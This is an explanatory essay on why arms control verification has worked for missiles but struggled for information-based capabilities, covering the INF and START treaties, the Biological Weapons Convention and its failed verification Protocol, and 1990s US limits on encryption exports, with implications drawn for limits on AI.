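# Verifying limits on software: why past arms control efforts failed and what may differ for AI

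## What verification involves and where software makes it hard

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states build, hold or use, and verification is how each party checks whether the others are complying. Governments found ways to verify limits on warships and missiles that worked for years at a time. They have had much less success with capabilities that consist mainly of information, such as code, designs and laboratory know-how. People can copy and hide these, and most are dual use, meaning they have both peaceful and forbidden uses. Governments have tried to limit such capabilities through the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, and through export rules on encryption and supercomputers. They have also tried to limit cyber weapons, but no treaty does so. Artificial intelligence (AI) involves both information and physical equipment, because a finished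 model is a file but training a large one takes thousands of specialised chips.

### How a missile treaty works

Verification starts with a defined limit, followed by declarations, monitoring, inspection, a judgement and a response. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, is among the most favourable cases for verification in arms control.

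The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side then made a declaration, a statement of its own holdings for the other to check. The declarations gave the number, location and technical characteristics of every item and were updated every six months, according to the U.S. State Department's archived *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Declarations help even when the declarer lies. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that a visit to a single base can expose a false base-by-base count, while disproving a false national total would take knowledge of many bases.

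Satellites did much of the monitoring under the INF Treaty, which forbade either side to interfere with them or conceal missiles from them. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* describes a first inventory 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect, then up to 20 short-notice visits a year for three years. It says observers were also present as crews burned missiles or cut them in half. According to the Federation of American Scientists, up to 30 foreign inspectors lived outside the gates of a missile plant at both Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah from July 1988 and checked the vehicles that came out. By June 1991 the two governments had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

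The last two steps were weaker. A joint commission discussed disputes, but each government decided for itself whether the other was complying and how to respond. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. By 2017 American officials were saying Russia had deployed it. Russia denied any breach and made counter-accusations, and in August 2019 the United States left the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring had been adequate, so the treaty failed after detection had largely worked.

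The START treaties applied the same methods to long-range missiles. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors counted the warheads on an opened missile through a soft cover that hid their shape. These methods depend on physical facts about missiles, which are large, come from a few known factories, must be tested in flights that radar can follow, and cannot be produced by copying an existing one. Even so, the earlier SALT I agreements of 1972 relied on satellites alone, without inspectors, because the Soviet government regarded inspection as espionage.

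### Six difficulties

Six things can defeat the sequence:

- *Unclear line*: permitted and forbidden work look alike. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can, rearranged, enrich it for bombs.
- *Free copies*: duplication costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. An inspector who watches a crew cut up a missile knows that it is gone, while an official who deletes a program may have another copy in a drawer.
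- *Few traces*: the activity gives off little that an outsider can detect. A worldwide sensor network picked up all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, but writing attack code takes only a desk and a computer.
- *Exposed secrets*: inspection reveals too much. An inspector who searches a ruler's palace for weapons also learns where the guards stand.
- *Ageing limits*: technology outruns the rule. Critics of nuclear inspection, Baker reports, say that the intervals between visits date from a time when enrichment was slower.
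- *No response*: violations go unpunished. The main American answer to the Russian cruise missile was to leave the INF Treaty, which freed Russia from the ban as well.

Nuclear and missile agreements have faced four of these difficulties and have sometimes overcome them. Information is especially easy to copy and leaves especially few traces, and both properties undermine the counting that missile treaties depend on.

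### When inspection reveals too little or too much

Arming is expensive for both sides, and if fear of cheating is what prevents a deal, a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom do so because what an inspector learns also helps an attacker.

In their model one state might arm while another watches and can answer with war or an arms race. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability *λ*. If it has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability *τ*. A deal creates a surplus *S*, the value the two sides save by neither arming nor fighting, and the watcher can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance. Let *G* stand for what successful arming would be worth to the cheat compared with punishment, and *δ* for the weight both sides give to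 the next period. The cheat stays honest only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

A state will keep a deal if the reward it expects to lose by cheating outweighs the temptation to cheat, less the cost of cheating. Better monitoring increases that expected loss, so every deal has a minimum level of monitoring, which is higher where cheating is quick or decisive. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum: beyond some degree of openness, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Sometimes spies and satellites meet the minimum on their own, and the states don't need inspectors. Otherwise, if the minimum exceeds the maximum, no level of inspection satisfies both sides and no deal is possible.

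One surprising result is that a deal would always be possible if inspections gave the inspecting side no militarily useful information, however great the temptation to cheat. The proof assumes that enough access makes detection certain. That is reasonable for a missile plant but doubtful for software, because even unlimited access to every declared computer would not rule out a copy elsewhere.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, almost always at Saddam Hussein's palaces or at the office that ran both weapons concealment and his personal security. He had reason to obstruct them, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was backing plots against him. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the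 trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. This assumes that Washington would have settled for disarmament.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard and spies could count the hulls. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers. Only inspectors could have told which it was making, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, and that spies might then have been enough to verify the ban. A wider ban is easier to check, but it also gives up peaceful uses.

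The INF talks show that the trade-off can change. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but backed away when officials in Washington realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The later version limited continuous monitoring to one plant on each side and used a sensor that recognised a banned missile without revealing the design of others. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence rather than strength. This change of mind in the Politburo helped make inspection tolerable, so the technical changes are only part of the explanation.

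### Which technologies are hardest to limit

Coe and Vaynman remark that warships should be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) develop this idea using two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy, which determines how much else an inspector would see. Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time.

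| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with varied monitoring | Warships, aircraft, artillery: treaties that rely on spying or restricted inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970, biotechnology since 1953: almost no treaties |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone" for arms control, with the bioweapons ban as the one exception. Nuclear technology falls outside it because an inspector in a reactor learns little about tanks or aircraft, even though a reactor programme looks much like the start of a bomb programme. Satellites moved towards the dead zone. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a craft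 that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it.

Coding the cases involves judgement, and the same success can have different explanations under the two theories. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, and SALT I succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to changes in the rockets. Military missiles had moved into silos, while space launchers had grown larger and stayed on known pads. Both the satellites and the rockets had changed, and the record does not clearly separate their effects.

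Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control for AI to fail because military and civilian systems will look alike, the evidence of a system's purpose will be inside its code, and the technology will be everywhere. They suggest rules on what states do with such systems instead of on what they possess. Their data set leaves out components such as microprocessors, so the forecast is better supported for AI software than for the chips it runs on. However, they expect that most of the technologies they excluded would fall in the same category as AI.

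### What the treaty record contains

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, came out of an April 2026 research sprint at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. It sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by level of oversight. Nearly 40% had none, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this is a share of agreements, as in its text, or of weapons, as in its heading. It counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. It also lists the SALT talks among the inspected treaties, which is wrong for SALT I. An agreement without formal oversight may still be easy to monitor, as the battleship limits were.

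In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as inspectors' access and whether inspections start automatically. START I scored 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54, while the bioweapons ban scored 19. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged only 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, and the researchers attribute the outliers to the politics of the negotiations. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but the gap between the missile treaties and the bioweapons ban is too wide for the weighting to explain.

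According to Baker's review of nuclear verification, the strongest widely used system for each kind of nuclear agreement has no known major failure, though few states have seriously tested those systems. Weaker, earlier systems did fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, at first inspected only the sites that states declared, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones. Part of Iraq's programme ran in buildings next to the inspected facilities. After that discovery in 1991, governments negotiated wider powers for the agency, but it still depends on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look.

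Baker, who did the research as a contractor for OpenAI, draws a more hopeful lesson for AI than Vaynman and Volpe do, but considers a narrower target, training runs on large numbers of specialised chips. Baker argues that the obstacles to verification there could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before, but only if engineers develop ways to check chips without exposing the data on them and governments set up a modest first system that they can strengthen later, since every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one.

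### Whether governments wanted limits

A rival explanation is that governments often refused limits because they wanted the capability, and used the difficulty of verification as an excuse. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims that states have in negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. A government that seeks advantage will favour limits where its rival leads and resist them where it leads itself. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further and argues that meaningful arms control is impossible, regardless of what inspectors can see, because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its adversaries want to overturn it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, makes the milder point that the question of why adversaries negotiate at all should be settled before the question of enforcement.

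Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state bent on superiority should prefer a bargain that fixes its lead to an arms race, because the bargain costs less. This argument is weaker for dual-use technology, because a government that wants AI or biotechnology for its economy and hospitals does not see development as an expense to avoid.

If verification is the real obstacle, states should reach agreement when checking gets easier. They did so between 1964 and 1972, though by then the Soviet arsenal had also caught up with the American one. If states are using verification as an excuse, good verification should not be enough. New START had one of the most thorough systems in the Uppsala scoring, yet Russia halted its inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Vladimir Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues,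 *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The treaty expired in February 2026, and that September DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that talks on a replacement had not begun.

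## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors, 1972–2026

The bioweapons ban is the one treaty in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, and governments agreed on it by leaving out verification. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It outlaws a whole class of weapon, but it has no inspectors and no organisation that could send any. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that keep the treaty's official texts, violated it on a huge scale from the beginning. An attempt to add inspections collapsed in 2001, and in December 2026 the members were still negotiating how to start a new attempt.

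### A ban defined by purpose

Under Article I of the Convention, members may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins unless the type and quantity fit a protective or other peaceful purpose. The Convention relies on this rule, which specialists call the general purpose criterion, instead of a list of forbidden germs. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the rule covers even pathogens nobody has discovered yet, so the ban keeps up with new science. Article I also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents or toxins for hostile use.

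That largely removes one of the six difficulties, ageing limits, but worsens another, the unclear line. Whether a vat of anthrax bacteria is legal depends on what its owner means to do with it. Vaccine makers and weapons makers both need fermenters, seed cultures and staff who can handle dangerous microbes. Defence is also a permitted purpose, and defence laboratories make small amounts of agent to test masks, detectors and vaccines. An inspector therefore has to look for signs of intent, such as a plant far bigger than its supposed market would need.

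Living agents can also be copied with almost no effort. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, point out that a small starting culture grows quickly, so limits on quantity have little value. A state can destroy its stockpile and later regrow it from a frozen sample.

These problems would have made inspection hard in 1972, but the negotiators never had to solve them. Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, after advisers told him that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing. Britain's draft treaty of that year would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use. The Soviet government refused to have inspectors on its territory, as it did in the SALT talks. The United States saw little to lose from a ban it could not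 check, because it had already given up the weapons. In August 1971 the American and Soviet governments put forward matching drafts without the British procedure.

In place of inspections, the convention has two short articles. Article V commits members to consult one another about any problem. Article VI lets a member complain to the UN Security Council and obliges all members to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but each of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 1997 Cuba used the consultation procedure to accuse the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft. Members met but could not establish whether this had happened. Russia made the first Article VI complaint in 2022, alleging that the United States ran weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected an inquiry, with two votes in favour, three against and ten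 abstentions. The charge had little support, but there were no standing inspectors who could have gone to the laboratories and settled the matter.

### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

Soon after signing the Convention, the Soviet leadership enlarged its weapons programme and hid much of it inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Officially, Biopreparat's institutes and factories made vaccines and other medical products. Together with the military laboratories, they employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom worked on making plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics. American satellites could photograph the buildings but could not show what the fermenters inside were for.

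An accident exposed the programme once. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, and the Soviet government replied that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock there, and meat can transmit it. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured American cities with case records to support the story, and several prominent scientists found it plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon to give up germ weapons.

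Tissue samples and the victims' locations proved that the bacteria had come from a military laboratory. KGB officers had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden the samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, acknowledged in May 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team that interviewed survivors and families and mapped where each victim had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line. In a 1994 paper, the team estimated that the escaped spores may have weighed less than a gram.

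The admission came thirteen years after the deaths, even though this violation had left far more traces than most would. The United States had suspected the right building almost from the start, but it had no way to get a doctor or an epidemiologist into the city, and without one it could not rule out the false explanation.

Defectors exposed the rest of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in October 1989 and described an effort much larger than Western intelligence agencies had believed. Kanatjan Alibekov, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, 17 years after the Convention entered into force, and later wrote about the programme as Ken Alibek.

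### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq shows what inspectors of biological sites can achieve when they have almost unlimited powers. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council made Iraq's disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and set up a commission, UNSCOM, to carry it out. Its inspectors could enter any site without notice, seize documents, question staff and install cameras. They had their own helicopters and the use of an American U-2 spy plane. The Council also kept an embargo on Iraqi oil, to last until it was satisfied that Iraq had disarmed.

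Even so, the inspectors took four years to uncover the biological programme. In August 1991 Iraq admitted only to some military research, which it called defensive. That September a team visited Al Hakam, the main production site. Iraq said the site made animal feed, and the inspectors saw no equipment that proved otherwise.

The breakthrough came from foreign suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for growing bacteria, in 1988. Inspectors could find only about 22 tonnes, which left 17 unaccounted for. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals and that rioters had destroyed much of it in 1991. But its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year in total, and the medium had arrived in drums of 25 kilograms or more, while hospitals buy it in small packets because it spoils once opened.

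On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads. UNSCOM had Al Hakam demolished in 1996.

The inspectors had caught Iraq's lie about production before Kamel left, so his defection explains only part of the result. They compared what Iraq had bought with what it could plausibly need, a method that works on dual-use goods without assumptions about the owner's intentions. But the method depends on large imports, so it would not detect a programme that made its own growth medium or needed kilograms instead of tonnes.

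Accounting was much less useful for proving that Iraq had stopped making biological weapons. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed them in 1991 but could produce few records to show it. Estimates of how much anthrax Iraq might still be hiding took the missing growth medium into account, and American and British officials cited such estimates when they argued for war in 2003. After the invasion, American-led search teams found no stockpile.

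### The visits between Russia, Britain and the United States

Inspectors dealing with Russia in the same years had similar skills but almost none of the power. After Pasechnik's defection, the American and British governments privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. Their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and kept them out of some rooms, but a scientist at an institute in Siberia let slip that it was working with smallpox. A Soviet delegation that included Alibekov toured American sites that December. By his own account, he saw that the American weapons programme had ended, but his superiors wanted a report saying it had not.

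In September 1992 the three governments agreed to reciprocal visits, first to civilian sites and later to military ones. Western teams visited Russian facilities in late 1993 and early 1994 and found production capacity that ordinary vaccine work did not seem to explain. The Russians then chose to visit sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. One was a plant in Vigo County, Indiana, that the US Army had built during the Second World War to make anthrax bombs and Pfizer had used to make antibiotics. The Russian visitors treated the plant's history as grounds for suspicion, much as the Western teams had treated the size of the Russian plants.

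The visits stopped when the parties turned to the military laboratories, including the one in Sverdlovsk. Russia would not open them on terms the other two accepted, and it demanded matching access to Western military sites and to sites in other countries. By the mid-1990s the talks had gradually ended. Russia faced no embargo for refusing, and the United States wanted its help securing the old Soviet nuclear arsenal. American drug companies later cited the Pfizer visits when they resisted inspection under the Convention.

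### Negotiating a Protocol, 1991–2001

Sverdlovsk and Iraq had shown that Articles V and VI were too weak, and in 1991 the members asked a group of government experts whether verification was technically possible. The group, known as VEREX, met four times between March 1992 and September 1993 and listed 21 possible measures. Some, such as declarations, satellite imagery and tracking scientific publications, needed no visit, while others, such as interviews, audits, sampling and permanent monitoring, required access to a site. The experts thought no single measure would be enough, but combinations could be useful.

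A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to build on that list. It met 24 times between January 1995 and August 2001 and drafted a Protocol, an additional treaty that members of the Convention could join. As Zanders and colleagues describe it, each state would first have declared its past weapons and defence programmes to a new organisation. Annual declarations would then have covered current defence work, laboratories with the highest levels of containment, places that handled listed pathogens and certain production plants. The drafters avoided quantity limits and tried to establish what each state was capable of.

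The organisation's staff would then have made up to 120 visits a year to sites picked at random, with at most seven in any one country. They could also have visited to clear up doubts about a declaration or to give help a state had requested. If one member suspected another of a violation, it could have asked for an investigation of a disease outbreak or a particular facility. The negotiators never fully settled how much access investigators would have, or how the governing council could stop an investigation.

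Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, compared the draft with what members already had. Their comparison, in shortened form:

| | Convention alone | Convention with the Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Annual returns, patchy where states send them at all | Compulsory, with measures against states that send none |
| Checks on declarations | None | Analysis, random visits, visits to resolve doubts |
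| Suspicion of a violation | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council | Consultation, then investigation |
| Suspicious outbreak | UN inquiry if the state concerned invites one | Field investigation |
| Suspicious facility | No access | Facility investigation |

By early 2001 several governments were holding up the text. Iran and some other developing countries wanted an end to the Australia Group, an informal club of states that coordinate their export controls on germs and equipment. Russia wanted definitions and thresholds, which would have narrowed a ban based on purpose. China objected to how much states would have to declare. In March the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text, and when negotiators met again on 23 July, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part accepted it as the basis for a final deal. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald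 Mahley, told them that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". Most delegations saw no point in continuing without the United States.

### Which objections were technical

The main American objections, which Zanders and colleagues sort into seven groups, were essentially that the Protocol would fail to catch cheats and would harm honest companies and defence laboratories. Visits to declared sites could expose the secrets of honest companies and still miss an undeclared weapons plant, so the two complaints are compatible, although critics called them contradictory.

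The claim about detection was technical and mostly right. A germ weapons plant can be small, temporary and ordinary-looking. In a secret project that the *New York Times* revealed in September 2001, a Pentagon team had built one in Nevada from commercially available equipment and used it to grow harmless relatives of anthrax. Pearson and colleagues reply that the group's mandate, which the United States had agreed to, was to strengthen the Convention and did not mention uncovering illicit activity, so the fair comparison is with the Convention alone. That is a good answer to the charge that the Protocol was worthless, but in making it they concede that a small hidden programme would probably have escaped detection. A programme like the Soviet one, with dozens of large sites and a deadly outbreak, would have been much harder to hide.

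A related objection was that no country could list every relevant facility, since the United States alone might have tens of thousands and they changed constantly. The draft didn't require a full list, and Pearson and colleagues expected a typical developed country to declare only tens of sites. The Americans answered that such a selection was arbitrary, and that most of the declared sites would be in the countries least likely to cheat. The short list made the system affordable but left out most of the places where cheating could happen.

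The American case was weaker on trade secrets. Declarations would have required no confidential business information, and seven visits a year across a whole country would have troubled few companies. Chemical firms already underwent inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Zanders and colleagues describe a study by Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. The study, which drew on exercises with outside experts, found that gentle visits might leave a company's innocence in doubt, and that companies could find such a result more damaging than a full inspection. This was a serious criticism of the draft, but it was a reason for stronger inspections, which Washington was not proposing.

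Declaring all biodefence work could show an enemy which agents a country could not detect or treat, but exemptions would let a violator hide banned work. This is the secrecy trade-off that Coe and Vaynman model. The United States was also running several secret defence projects whose legality under the Convention Zanders and colleagues call questionable, and its unwillingness to open them to scrutiny contributed to the rejection. The CIA, for example, had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials said the purpose was defensive, but Article I bans weapons designed to deliver germs and makes no explicit exception for defensive tests.

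The remaining objections were political or legal. The United States wanted to protect its export controls, feared that new definitions would narrow the ban and doubted that the Senate would ratify the result.

The American record is the strongest part of Pearson and colleagues' case. In 1994 the United States had proposed a binding system with short-notice inspections of commercial, academic and government sites, and Mahley had spoken in favour of a binding regime. In the negotiations that followed, it submitted 16 of more than 450 working papers by their count, against 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa, and often asked for weaker provisions. Zanders and colleagues also find that American papers blunted several measures, and blame a deadlock between government departments in Washington. The United States had therefore helped to weaken the text it rejected as too weak. Pearson and his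 co-authors had long advocated the Protocol, but the documents support them on this point.

Several other governments shared some of the American worries but were willing to keep negotiating. At a conference that November, the United States offered alternatives such as national criminal laws, a code of ethics for scientists and UN investigations of suspicious outbreaks. It wanted the Security Council to decide on each investigation and opposed investigations of facilities, although the Sverdlovsk outbreak had come from one. Two hours before the conference was due to close, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The conference broke up without a final declaration. Problems of detection and secrecy would have limited what any Protocol could achieve, but the United States could have kept negotiating despite them.

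### The working group set up in 2022

Pearson and colleagues predicted that rejection would leave no early prospect of strengthening the ban by other means, and they were right. Members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when a conference set up a working group on the Convention as a whole. The treaty's only permanent staff is a support unit that began with three people in 2006 and now has four.

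The group works by consensus, so any member can block it. The verification proposals it has been negotiating are modest. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends another working group, which would study compulsory declarations, on-site measures, investigations and a possible new agency. That group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. Even if the Geneva talks succeeded completely, several more years of talks would follow before any inspector could start work. In August 2026 the chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, suggested looking instead for decisions that could take effect at the 2027 conference.

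Some of the disputes date from the 1990s. At the February 2026 session, according to CBW Events, the United States wanted verification to cover only Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks. Other states wanted it to cover every article, including Article X, which promises the exchange of peaceful technology. That would let them challenge export controls as violations. Delegates also disagreed about whether all the measures had to be legally binding.

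*The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that by the end of the August session, members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft text, including almost all of the disputed list of topics for the verification talks. The figure overstates how close they were, because agreement on each part lapses if members don't agree on the whole text. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States was holding out on several points of its own. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding".

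The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end four days later. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the Convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also credited it with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years. CBW Events similarly argues that germ weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and that the Convention deserves much of the credit. The Convention may well have made the weapons shameful to own, but many armies also doubted their usefulness, and secret programmes are hard to count.

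### The proposal to verify the treaty with AI

On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was a surprise after 24 years of American resistance to verification. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to use the political opening and not to dwell on the details.

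The United States never gave details of its proposal. Jean Pascal Zanders, lead author of the 2002 study, described what happened to it in Geneva in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* in January 2026. The United States submitted no working paper. On 15 December 2025 it held a lunchtime event at which Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed possible uses of AI, such as helping states fill in their annual returns, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains and improving the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his final paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The speakers sidestepped questions about how anyone would test such a system or keep confidence in it. The members' annual meeting was in formal session only on that day, because Russia had blocked its agenda. CBW Events' daily accounts of the February and August 2026 sessions record American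 positions on the scope and legal force of verification, but no proposal for an AI system.

The idea has some merit as an aid to inspectors. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, but could help them collect and compare information. The discovery in Iraq came from comparing import records with hospital demand, and software could now run similar checks across trade data, publications and declarations for many countries at once. However, UNSCOM had supplier records and the power to demand an explanation. Under the Convention, annual returns are incomplete and nobody has the right to visit a site when the figures are inconsistent. If an American system flagged a government, that government could dismiss the finding as easily as the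 Soviet Union dismissed American suspicions about Sverdlovsk.

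## Export limits on encryption and supercomputers, 1976–2006

The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons by their purpose and sets no quantities, but in the 1990s the United States set numerical limits on computing exports. It limited the length of the secret keys in exported encryption software and the speed of exported computers. The US government imposed these limits on its own companies, and the countries it worried about had agreed to nothing. Allied governments kept similar export control lists, first through CoCom, a Cold War committee that withheld technology from the Soviet bloc, and from 1996 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser group that later added intrusion software to its list.

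### What a key length means

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The method is usually public, but the key, a string of ones and zeros called bits, is secret. If the method has no weakness, an eavesdropper has to try the keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, about 72 quadrillion.

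The US government approved a 56-bit cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in November 1976 for its own unclassified data. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman soon warned that for about $20 million a government could build a machine to try every DES key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built one for less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, which gives these times for a complete search:

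2⁵⁶ keys ÷ 90 billion a second ≈ 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

2⁴⁰ keys ÷ 90 billion a second ≈ 12 seconds

On average a search finds the key halfway through, and the machine took only 56 hours to win a public code-breaking contest that July. Trying every 128-bit key, the length good products already used, would have taken it more than 100 billion billion years. Longer keys added almost no expense or inconvenience for users, so foreign customers who accepted the export limit gave up protection they could easily have had.

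### Encryption as a munition

Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the State Department kept a Munitions List of goods that companies could not export without a licence. The list included encryption, along with tanks and missiles. The department consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), which had an interest in the decisions because it intercepts foreign communications. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software with 40-bit keys. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, products with longer keys counted as munitions before 1996.

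A bank and an army can use the same cipher, so officials could not sort products by purpose. One response was to use key length as a stand-in. The edition of Notes software that Lotus sold to foreign customers in 1996 illustrates the reasoning. It used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA a way to read 24 of the bits, which left the agency 40 to search.

Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but officials hoped export limits would influence the home market too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, because most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product. Netscape, however, made two versions of its web browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 a researcher in France broke a message from the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations.

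In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved export control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. For two years, it also raised the key-length limit to 56 bits for companies that submitted a plan to build in key recovery, which lets an authorised third party obtain the key. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. Key recovery was a milder version of the government's 1993 Clipper chip, which came with a spare key for officials.

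### How the key limits failed

The first serious breach came in June 1991, before the 40-bit rule existed, when the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet, and volunteers abroad did much of the work on the second version, which had 128-bit keys. Federal investigators spent almost three years examining whether Zimmermann had exported a munition, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction would not have removed the copies already abroad. The control failed mainly because people could copy the program for free, but also because copying left few traces, since a customs officer cannot see a file leave the country.

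The rules also exempted printed books. In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could export a cryptography textbook but not a floppy disk containing the source code (the program text that people write) printed in the book. PGP's publisher used this exemption in 1997 by printing the whole program. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to make a legal copy.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence to publish a cipher he had written. A federal judge ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and in May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publication. But the appeals court withdrew its opinion that autumn to rehear the case before more judges,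 and the government changed the rules before the rehearing could take place.

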